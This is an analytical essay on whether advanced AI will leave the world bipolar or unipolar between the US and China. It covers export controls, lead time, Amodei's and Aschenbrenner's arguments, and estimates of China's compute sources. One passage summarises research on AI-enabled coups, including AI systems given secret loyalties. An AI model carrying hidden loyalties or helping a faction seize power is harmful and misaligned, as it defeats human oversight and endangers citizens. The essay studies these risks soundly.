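# Bipolar and unipolar futures for advanced AI: how access to chips and lead time might decide which country dominates

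## The question and the terms it uses

Companies in the United States and China make almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, called frontier models. Whether both countries will still have the most powerful AI some years from now is an open question. In a bipolar AI world, both would have it, at or near parity, while in a unipolar AI world only one country, alone or with its allies, would have it.

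Companies train and run these models on specialised chips in data centres, and the computing power the chips supply is called compute. American firms and their suppliers in allied countries make the best chips, so the US government can restrict who buys them. Some people therefore expect chip sales to decide whether the world becomes bipolar or unipolar. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that the outcome depends on whether China can get millions of chips. This expectation assumes that more chips produce better models, that the better models arrive early enough to matter, and that their early arrival brings power over other states. The terms "bipolar" and "unipolar" come from an older field, where they have a different meaning, and using them here can make these separate claims look like one.

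### Poles in international relations

Scholars of international relations classify periods of history by their number of great powers, or poles. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) uses a definition that goes back to Kenneth Waltz. A pole commands an especially large share of the resources that states can use to achieve their ends, and it excels in every component of state power: population and territory, natural resources, economy, armed forces and institutional competence. By this definition, the world had four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s. Whether a state qualifies depends on its power relative to other states, whatever its absolute size. Real cases can be hard to classify, and during the Cold War analysts argued over whether the Soviet Union had enough of the components to qualify.

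The number of great powers affects what each one has to worry about. Waltz (2000) argued that competition among several great powers is more complicated than competition between two, because each government has more rivals whose strength it may misjudge and because it is hard to tell how firmly a coalition will hold. With two powers, each has essentially one rival to assess. Waltz considered a change in the number of poles, like a change in weaponry, to be a large shift that does not transform international politics, and he thought the past could still serve as a guide afterward.

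The columnist Charles Krauthammer (1990), in *The Unipolar Moment*, applied the idea to the end of the Cold War. He saw a single pole, the United States backed by its Western allies, at a time when many commentators expected Japan and Germany to become poles because of their strong economies. Krauthammer argued that a great power needs more than wealth, and he pointed to how little either country had done when Iraq invaded Kuwait. He thought only the United States had the military, diplomatic, political and economic means to be decisive in any conflict it chose to enter. He called this a moment because he expected other powers to equal the United States in perhaps a generation.

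### Counting a technology instead of total power

Writers on AI use "unipolar" and "bipolar" to describe how many countries have one technology, whereas scholars of polarity use them to describe how many countries excel in everything. China could have no frontier models and still have its population, industry and nuclear weapons, so the world could be unipolar in AI but bipolar in the older sense.

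Scholars also disagree about how many poles the world has today. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, argue that the United States has become less dominant over the past twenty years but is still securely the most powerful country. Joshua Shifrinson, in a reply posted by CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, accepts that the United States is the strongest country but considers unipolarity over. Daniel Drezner, in *It Is a Bipolar World Whether Folks Like It or Not*, counts two poles and disagrees with Emma Ashford and Evan Cooper, who count several. All of these scholars are arguing about total power, so counting frontier models would not settle their disagreement.

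A country "has" a model when firms under its jurisdiction have it, since companies build frontier models and several American companies compete with one another. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper with two scenarios for US-China competition in 2028, treats Chinese laboratories this way, as subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party. There is also no agreed point at which a close follower turns a unipolar AI world into a bipolar one. If the leader's models pass an important threshold in March and the follower's pass it in November, the world was unipolar for eight months on a strict count. Whether that matters depends on what the leader could do in that time.

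### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

A unipolar AI world, in which one country leads in AI, is less drastic than a singleton or a world where one country rules the others. Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or even a moral code that enforces itself across the globe. A singleton could therefore arise without any one country leading in AI. A country could also lead in AI without ruling the others. If another country led, for example, the Chinese government might still collect its own taxes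 and guard its own borders.

*Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the term as strategic superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The entry adds that what suffices depends on the holder's circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough now. A holder could have this advantage and decline to dominate, in which case no singleton would result. Bostrom considers a singleton a plausible result of a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, because the leader could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. But a country could have the only frontier models in the world and still lack a decisive advantage, for instance if a rival's nuclear weapons deterred it.

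The United States after the Soviet collapse in 1991 illustrates how a country can be far stronger than others without controlling them. According to figures compiled by Ikenberry and colleagues, it produced over a quarter of world output at current prices in 2006 and accounted for 46% of the world's defence spending. In 2004 it spent more than six times as much on military research as Germany, Japan, France and Britain combined. Ikenberry and colleagues add that this did not make it omnipotent. Other powers could contest American forces in or near their own homelands, especially where nuclear deterrence was credible.

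In 1999, Samuel Huntington listed the frustrations of American power in *The Lonely Superpower*. Sanctions worked only when other countries joined in, and fewer and fewer did. Missile strikes cost little but achieved little by themselves. Larger interventions needed the approval of an international organisation, the participation of allies and practically no casualties. Fidel Castro had outlasted eight American presidents, and Slobodan Milosevic and Saddam Hussein were still in power. Huntington concluded that the world was "uni-multipolar" rather than unipolar. He used "unipolar" only for a system in which one superpower can settle important issues alone and no combination of other states can stop it, as in the classical world under Rome.

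In *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, Krauthammer (2002) repeated Brooks and Wohlforth's earlier reply that no state could pass a test of unipolarity that requires it to achieve all its goals everywhere by itself. That is a fair point about definitions, but his own account of the 1991 Gulf War shows that American power had real limits. With the Iraqi army in flight, the American government liberated Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in office, partly because its Arab allies would have deserted a campaign to remove him.

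Much of this dispute arises because Huntington includes influence in his definition of unipolarity. Ikenberry and colleagues use the word only for the distribution of material resources and treat influence as a separate question. Their usage suits AI better because it separates possession of the models from the effects of possessing them. The American case should not carry too much weight, however. *Unipolarity: a structural perspective*, a chapter in a volume edited by Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2012), acknowledges that scholars have little theory and little evidence about how unipolar systems work. Although one case is enough to refute the idea that a sole superpower always gets its way, it cannot establish what a sole possessor of very powerful AI would be able to do.

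### How chips become better models

An advanced AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the process of setting them. In pretraining, a company feeds the model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights so that it predicts the text better. In a later stage, the company uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This stage became a focus of spending in 2024. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, also takes compute, so a country could have an excellent model but too few chips to use it widely.

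A developer needs compute for more than the final training run. Gregory Allen made this point about the Chinese company DeepSeek in written testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives. DeepSeek's model had reportedly cost about $5 million, but that figure left out the hundreds of experiments before the final run, the fine-tuning after it and all of the inference.

So far, models have improved fairly regularly as training compute has increased, and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Amodei, who was among the first to document them, illustrates the pattern with round numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each further gain of 20 percentage points requires ten times the spending. Scaling laws summarise past results and don't guarantee that the next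 tenfold increase will bring the same gain.

Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building and training models, shifts the whole curve. If an innovation halves the compute needed for a given result, Amodei calls it a 2x compute multiplier. A developer could then reach the 40% score for $5 million instead of $10 million, or keep spending $10 million and score about 46%, which would previously have cost $20 million. Amodei says companies nearly always do the latter, because a more capable model is worth more to them than the saving. Most multipliers are small, around 1.2x, and 10x multipliers appear only occasionally.

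Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so it measures chips and methods on one scale. A developer with three times as many equivalent chips as a rival and methods twice as efficient has six times the rival's effective compute. Amodei reports that his team estimated algorithmic progress at about 1.68x a year in 2020, and he guessed in early 2025 that the rate had risen to about 4x. At 4x a year, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls to a sixteenth in two years. Both estimates come from a company head with a strong position on chip policy.

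A trained model's weights are stored as a file. A company can keep the file on its own servers and sell access to the model, or it can publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with enough hardware can then download, run and modify the model. Anthropic points out that users can also remove the developer's safeguards. Open-weight release makes it harder to count poles, because a country can run a model that none of its own companies could have trained, although it still needs chips for inference.

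An export control is a rule that requires a seller to get a government licence before shipping listed goods to listed countries or firms. The goods that matter here are AI chips and the machines that make them. The rules can define listed chips by a performance threshold. Allen describes American rules that used two measures, total processing power and interconnect speed, which is the rate at which chips working together exchange data. A manufacturer can respond by designing a weaker product for the restricted market, as Nvidia did with the H800, a degraded version of its H100.

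### Lead time and capability gap

When people say that one country is ahead in AI, they may be referring to its lead time or to the capability gap. Lead time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. Amodei used this measure when he judged a DeepSeek model to be close to American models seven to ten months older, and Anthropic uses it when it writes of a possible lead of 12 to 24 months. The capability gap is how much more the leader's models can do than the follower's at the same moment.

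Suppose the leader's models improve by 10 points a year on some test and the follower reaches each level twelve months later. The lead time is twelve months and the capability gap is 10 points. If the leader's pace rises to 20 points a year and the lead time stays at twelve months, the gap grows to 20 points.

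## The argument that chip supply decides between the two futures

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1 in January 2025, and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%. Many people took R1 to show that a Chinese company could match American ones for a few million dollars, which would make it pointless to restrict chip sales. Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* to argue the opposite. His argument comes down to six premises:

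1. Building AI that surpasses nearly everyone at nearly every task will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Such AI will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
2. Several American companies will have the chips.
3. China can get millions of chips only from abroad, because its own will not compete with American ones any time soon.
4. Well-enforced export controls can prevent China from getting them, and nothing else can.
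5. If China gets the chips, both countries will have the AI. China could then direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses, which together with its large industrial base could help it take a commanding lead in everything.
6. If China does not get the chips, only the United States and its allies will have the AI, at least temporarily. Because AI can eventually help make smarter AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

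Amodei concludes from the first four premises that export controls are the most important factor in whether the world becomes unipolar or bipolar. He uses the last two to explain why the outcome matters.

He never states premise 3 outright. In a footnote he says only that Chinese chips won't compete any time soon, quoting an article he wrote with Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser. They described Huawei's Ascend chips as substantially less capable than Nvidia's best and doubted that China could make enough of them. But the argument requires the stronger claim in premise 3, because if China could make millions of adequate chips at home, controls on foreign sales would not decide between the two futures.

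DeepSeek's low costs threaten the claim that powerful AI needs millions of chips, and Amodei spends much of the essay defending that claim. He assumes that the cost of a given level of performance falls about fourfold each year, and that DeepSeek's base model was about a factor of two behind the best American models on the scaling curve. A model that far behind, built a year later, should cost about an eighth as much (4 × 2), so even an eightfold saving would have fit the trend. And because companies spend such savings on building better models, the leading companies keep buying more chips.

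DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. Nvidia had sold some of them legally, and smugglers had probably brought in others. Amodei doesn't consider this a failure of the controls, because he believes they were never meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He argues that traders can hide $1 billion of business but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion, and that a million chips may be physically difficult to smuggle. He also thinks DeepSeek's engineers are very talented, which helps his case in one respect because it suggests that China lacks chips rather than talent.

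### How each future is supposed to tip

Amodei doesn't expect either future to be stable. He thinks that under parity, the balance could tip towards China because of its military focus and industrial base. If China is excluded, he thinks it could tip towards the United States and its allies because AI helps build AI. But both factors would be present in either future. Under parity, each country would have AI that speeds up AI research, so a small American lead might grow. And without the most powerful models, China would still have its factories and military priorities.

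The two futures lead to opposite results only if military focus matters more than self-improving AI when both countries have the AI, but less when only one does. This is plausible, since a drone factory is worth less to a country whose software is far behind, but Amodei doesn't argue for it.

In *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, the news site 404 Media made the simpler objection that American AI companies also do military work. OpenAI had already partnered with the defence company Anduril, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft regularly compete for military contracts. This doesn't refute Amodei, who claims only that China could do more. But he doesn't compare the two countries' military use of AI, and his claim about parity depends on that comparison.

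He says it "seems likely" that China could direct more resources to military uses. But he claims only "at least the possibility" of a durable advantage in the unipolar world, and he calls it unclear whether that world would last. His case is therefore stronger for avoiding parity than for expecting permanent American leadership. Avoiding parity is also closer to his stated aim of keeping authoritarian countries from military dominance while letting everyone share the scientific and medical benefits of AI.

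### Earlier versions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, would give its holders a decisive military advantage. He wanted an alliance of democracies to be about two years ahead of China rather than two months. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he proposed, it would offer its adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in their affairs if they accepted rules against spreading dangerous technology.

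Unlike Amodei, Aschenbrenner did not think that chips would decide the outcome. Chinese factories could already make chips with a 7-nanometre process, the generation that Nvidia used for its A100, and he considered this good enough. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B delivered between a third and half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip, a handicap that China could overcome by spending more. He acknowledged that nobody knew how many of these chips China could produce.

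Aschenbrenner expected electric power to limit the largest data centres more than chip supply would. On his figures, China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He thought the main American advantage would be better algorithms, which might be worth as much as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he believed security at American laboratories was so weak that China could steal these algorithms. His most urgent recommendation was therefore to lock down the laboratories.

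Amodei gave chips a larger role in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting lead, "even just a temporary one", to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, much as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology under the Atoms for Peace programme in the 1950s. Eventually its adversaries would do better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

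Amodei wrote that if everything went well, the result could be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the stronger position. At the time, he thought AI would probably come to build better AI, but that this would matter less than readers might imagine because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit its effects. A few months later, he gave this same process as his reason for thinking a temporary lead could become durable.

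### From a number of chips to a number of months

By January 2026, the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. In an interview at Davos, Amodei called this "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Later that month, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the feedback loop of AI building AI had already started. He warned of a "runaway advantage", in which the leading country might extend its lead and become difficult to catch.

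In the same essay, Amodei wrote that chip restrictions could slow autocracies down by a few years at most, because China will eventually build its own chips. In early 2025, he had told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. That seemed almost irrelevant to him, since he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. If powerful AI arrives much later than this, the restrictions will do less to decide who has it first. Amodei says he would still oppose selling American chips to China in that case, because China is determined to develop its own chip industry whether or not it can buy them.

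Anthropic restated the argument in May 2026 with its two scenarios for 2028. In the favourable one, the US government tightens its export controls, helps stop Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and promotes American AI at home and abroad. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. If an American laboratory released a much better model in 2028, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

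In the unfavourable scenario, the government fails to act and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China still gains because it puts its slightly weaker models to use across its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does, and because Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries.

Anthropic divides the contest into four fronts: intelligence (who has the most capable models), domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience, meaning political stability during the economic changes that AI brings. It considers intelligence the most important, but says fast adoption and cheap exports could give China advantages that outweigh its weaker models. It also objects to calling the contest a race, because there is no finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

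| | Amodei, January 2025 | Anthropic, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What matters about compute | Whether China gets millions of chips | How far China's compute falls short of America's |
| How Chinese laboratories keep up | Talent, plus chips they bought legally or through smugglers | Talent, smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation |
| Better future | Only the US and its allies have powerful AI | American models lead by 12 to 24 months |
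| Worse future | Parity, which could tip towards China | China is a few months behind but adopts AI faster |
| Main policies | Export controls | Export controls, limits on model access, promotion of American AI |

The most important change is from an absolute number of chips to a relative lead. Amodei's own figures show why a fixed number was a poor test. Suppose some level of ability takes 4 million chips to reach in 2027. If better methods cut the requirement fourfold each year, any developer that knows the methods needs 1 million chips in 2028 and 250,000 in 2029. A country that can't get millions of chips may well still reach that level, but later. By then the leader will have used its larger supply to build something better, so the follower can reach each level and still be behind.

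This makes the newer argument more realistic but harder to check. Anyone with good enough data could count China's chips, but a lead measured in months also depends on algorithms, talent, theft and the choice of test.

Anthropic's denial that there is a finish line is also hard to reconcile with the rest of its paper, which refers to "locking in" a lead and calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity". If having a lead makes it easier to extend, there may be a point after which the follower can't catch up. That point would be close to a finish line even if the competition formally continued.

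### Other possible outcomes

If we assume American companies will have powerful AI, then China will either have it too or not. Amodei's two futures therefore cover every case, but only because he treats having powerful AI as all or nothing.

Anthropic's scenarios are more detailed and leave out more possible outcomes, because each one combines results on several fronts that might not occur together. For example, American models might be 18 months ahead while Chinese companies and ministries make much better use of older ones. The gap might also stay roughly the same. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, so judged only on model quality, its unfavourable scenario for 2028 resembles the situation at that time.

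Amodei describes a stable balance that he would consider terrible. Several powers might each have powerful AI, with none able to overcome the others, and each could use it to repress its own population. Those populations would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with. He likens this to the rival blocs of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In his 2025 essay, he warned that a bipolar world might not stay balanced, but this scenario would be dangerous even if the balance held.

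Several critics think the main omission is an agreement not to race. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner doesn't adequately consider a pause and is too pessimistic about international collaboration. 404 Media asked why countries couldn't choose not to turn AI into a weapon, and suggested that the United States start with its own companies. The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

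Amodei replied in his interview with ChinaTalk that no authority stands above the United States and China to enforce a bargain. He thinks treaties might make things 10% safer and that governments should take that 10%. He also thinks truly convincing evidence of a danger to civilisation could change both governments' behaviour, but in early 2025 he didn't believe such evidence existed. These are reasons to think an agreed slowdown is unlikely, but it should stay on the list of possible outcomes, particularly since Amodei has named the kind of evidence that would make it more likely.

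### Other ways to gain or lose the lead

In his 2025 essay, Amodei says that only export controls can prevent China from getting millions of chips. He infers that the controls are the most important factor in whether the future is unipolar or bipolar.

Anthropic has since undermined the first claim by saying that Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital to pay for the compute they would need. If so, a lack of money would also limit how many chips they could buy, at least until the Chinese government or investors made up the difference.

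A bigger problem with the inference to the second claim is that China might get powerful AI without importing millions of chips. Aschenbrenner worried that China would steal a finished model's weights. It could then catch up without a training run of its own, though it would still need chips to run the model. Distillation is a slower way to get a similar result. Anthropic says distillation gives Chinese laboratories nearly the best capabilities at a fraction of the cost, though it also requires some minimum amount of compute.

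Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and they keep any model they have trained even if they later lose access. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that renting was a less immediate concern because the chips' owner can cut off access instantly, whereas a company that owns its chips can keep using them to make new models. He added that governments would eventually need to stop it, at least on a large scale. A year later, Anthropic put foreign data centres among the first loopholes it wanted the US government to close.

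Amodei's more recent wording is easier to defend. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls blocking chips and chipmaking tools "perhaps the most important single action we can take". That could be true even if theft, money and electricity also have large effects.

### Who in the West would hold the power

Amodei's unipolar world is one in which "the US and its allies" have powerful AI. The phrase suggests a single actor, but in Anthropic's favourable scenario every leading laboratory is in the United States. Allied companies supply what the laboratories need. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their circuits, and South Korean and Japanese companies provide other essential parts. If a country has a model only when firms under its jurisdiction have it, these allies would have no frontier models and would be suppliers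 and customers of the United States.

As a supplier of chipmaking machines, the Netherlands has some influence over how tight the export controls on China are. The United States can't keep advanced machines out of China without the Dutch government's help, and if the Dutch company ASML sold and serviced them freely, China could make more and better chips of its own. The Netherlands has much less influence over what American companies or the American government do with the AI models trained on advanced chips.

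Taiwan is in a more dangerous position, because American AI companies rely on its chip factories and China claims the island. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chips on which the American lead depends. Aschenbrenner compared the situation to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960. He noted that forecasts of human-level AI and of a possible Chinese invasion both pointed to about 2027.

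Under the entente strategy, the coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that support it, but this would not by itself give them control over the technology. An ally that uses American models through American servers could lose access if it fell out with Washington, much as a Chinese company could lose access to rented chips. Joint control would need rules about who holds the model weights and who can veto their military use, and neither Amodei's essays nor Anthropic's paper proposes any.

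It is also unclear who would be in charge within the United States. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take the lead by 2027 or 2028, with the main laboratories merging more or less voluntarily into a national project. He feared that otherwise the heads of private companies might have the power to "literally coup the US government". In his view, courts, laws and military norms have kept government power in check for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that the political changes he predicted have mostly failed to happen or been reversed, while his forecasts about computing and energy have been more accurate.

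A government project would not necessarily be safer, because a president could use advanced AI to seize power just as a chief executive could. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone who wants to seize power today needs help from many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could remove this check by doing their work. The paper describes three routes to a coup. Leaders could staff the armed forces and government with AI systems that are loyal to them personally, insiders could give AI systems secret loyalties that others fail to detect, or a few people could get exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

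On this reasoning, merging the laboratories would leave fewer company heads with dangerous power but make it easier for whoever ran the merged project to gain exclusive access. Much would depend on the project's internal safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features to reduce the risks if the US government takes direct control of AI development.

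Amodei shares some of these concerns. He ranks democratic governments second among the actors he fears might abuse powerful AI, after the Chinese Communist Party. Non-democratic countries with large data centres are third, and AI companies, including his own, are fourth. He worries that a handful of people could use a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He wants an absolute ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and possibly oversight of autonomous weapons from outside the executive branch. He also thinks Western governments can restrain AI companies by putting them all under the same law.

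Those restraints would have to come from domestic politics, since denying chips to China would not create them. Denying chips could even make a lack of restraints more dangerous, because a faction that captured American AI in a unipolar world would face no foreign rival with comparable systems. Parity with China would provide such a rival, but it would not protect either country's citizens from their own government.

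### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, and the policies it recommends would help its business. In its favourable scenario, Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a narrow group of autocracies. Action against distillation would also make it harder for rivals to copy Anthropic's models. Some opponents of the controls also have a financial interest. Nvidia, for example, wants to sell chips in China and argues that restrictions send Chinese customers to Huawei.

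A commercial motive doesn't make the argument wrong, and Amodei has substantial reasons that have nothing to do with market share. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse to be cruel. Powerful AI could remove that limit. If an autocracy also had a large lead, other countries might be unable to defend themselves against it. He also wants the American lead to be large enough that developers can use part of it to work on safety, though he told ChinaTalk that this plan "may be futile".

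Some of what he says is hard to explain as self-interest. He told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, and he has called for close scrutiny of AI companies, including his own. He says many people warned him that opposing government policy could bring his company unfavourable treatment. He adds that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold during the year it opposed government policy, so the opposition doesn't seem to have hurt the company much.

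Anthropic's conflict of interest matters most where readers have to rely on its judgement. Outsiders can assess the arguments that a million chips are hard to smuggle and that automated repression would need fewer willing enforcers. They are less able to assess Anthropic's belief that the right policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and Anthropic is not an ideal source for that estimate because it would profit from those policies.

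## Access to computing power: how much China has and where it comes from

By several estimates, China already has the "millions of chips" that Amodei wanted to deny it in 2025. In October 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that China had access to the equivalent of about 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology news site. Chinese models still trail American ones, partly because these millions include old chips, rented chips and chips that are never used to train a frontier model.

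### What the estimates count

Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this method but warns that it ignores memory and software. For example, the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200 but a lot of memory bandwidth, so it may be better than the H100 at running finished models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, yet they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents.

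The smuggled share of China's compute also depends on whether the total includes rented chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's compute. But its total, from *Diversion and resale* (2026), leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk puts these at about 1 million H100-equivalents, and adding them would reduce the smuggled share to less than a quarter.

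The United States now has about five times as much AI computing power as China. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites Epoch AI data that give the United States nearly three-quarters of the world's total and China just over 14%. The gap in new production is much larger. Feith (2026), in a text published by the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that the United States will produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026 (the B300 is a newer Nvidia chip), against 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei. That is a ratio of at least 43 to one, but it leaves out every Chinese chipmaker except Huawei, and American companies sell many of their chips abroad.

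Most chips answer users' requests, recommend videos or sit idle rather than train frontier models. ServerNews reports that the American advantage is about 16 to one if we count only compute for training. Asia Financial's *Subsidies And Homegrown Tech* reports that China was using only about 30% of its AI computing capacity in mid-2025. Local governments had built many data centres in remote provinces with few customers and too little technical expertise.

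### Four sources of compute

China can import chips legally, make its own, smuggle them or rent them in other countries. ChinaTalk estimated the compute from each source in April 2026, and IFP did so in October.

| Source | ChinaTalk, April 2026 (90% range) | IFP, for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | 846,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 (560,000–1.1 million) | 1.7 million |
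| Smuggling | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 1 million |
| Renting abroad | 1.03 million (600,000–1.8 million) | 1 million |
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | 4.6 million |

The IFP figures for each source come from Heffernan's summary, and they add up to the total that ServerNews reported. The two columns seem to differ mostly because of their dates. Chinese-made chips account for nearly half of the difference. IFP estimates that the stock of these chips was 743,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is lower than ChinaTalk's estimate, and expects Chinese companies to add another 986,000 during 2026.

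ChinaTalk tried to check its total by estimating the work that Chinese chips have to do. A second article, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimates that running AI models for users takes 237,000 H100-equivalents working around the clock. Chips in service typically work at about 55% of capacity, so China would need 431,000 for this. Training adds 128,000. The article then assumes that only 20% of installed chips are working at a given moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million.

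This agrees almost exactly with the first count, but the agreement is weak evidence because ChinaTalk considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last assumption. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

The Chinese government reported 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second, and an H100 performs about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic or two in 8-bit. The official figure could therefore mean 1.6 million H100s if the government counted 16-bit operations, or 800,000 if it counted 8-bit. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China is about 1.8 million.

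### Legal imports

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia kept selling there by offering the A800 and H800, which had slower connections than the restricted chips but nearly the same computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS restricted those chips too.

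BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped connection speed as a criterion and used performance density, which relates a chip's processing power to its size. It also required licences for exports to 43 countries to make it harder to send chips to China through other countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. But Nvidia could still sell China a chip with much less processing power and plenty of memory bandwidth, and it sold the H20 there until the US government required a licence for that chip in April 2025.

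IFP's figure for legal imports is nearly twice ChinaTalk's. H200 sales probably don't explain much of the increase, at least in early 2026. In January, BIS began considering licences for chips like the H200 case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, according to AI Central (2026). Chinese companies have also ordered weaker Nvidia cards that comply with the controls. Heffernan cites reports of more than $35 billion in such orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, though the cards may not have been delivered yet.

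### Chinese-made chips

Huawei dominates Chinese AI chip production. ChinaTalk estimates that China has acquired 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C, which together provide more than three-quarters of the computing power from Chinese-made chips, measured in H100-equivalents. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and Hygon supply most of the rest.

Company reports make these chips easier to count than smuggled or rented ones. Their computing power is harder to estimate, because converting chip counts into computing power relies on advertised speeds. According to ChinaTalk, it is an open question how well Huawei's chips and software perform in practice.

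China's chip industry also relies on foreign suppliers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 and says Huawei's share could shrink without access to foreign memory. Other Chinese companies design chips that foreign factories make or package. Until November 2026, those factories could certify for themselves that these chips needed no licence. After BIS tightened this rule, TSMC and Samsung began pausing some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Chinese phone makers, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. The United States may therefore be able to cut off some of the chips counted as domestic.

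### Smuggling

Smugglers divert chips from buyers outside China, and dealers resell them inside the country, where selling them is legal. Epoch AI estimated the quantity smuggled in two ways, one based on each stage.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected allegations of diversion from indictments and news investigations. The allegations covered about 280,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never reached China and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each probably sells and added an allowance for smuggling that bypasses dealers, which gave 700,000. Combining the two estimates produced the median of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

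In the first method, two cases account for about nine-tenths of the alleged compute. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. In the other, Bloomberg reported that chips were apparently missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

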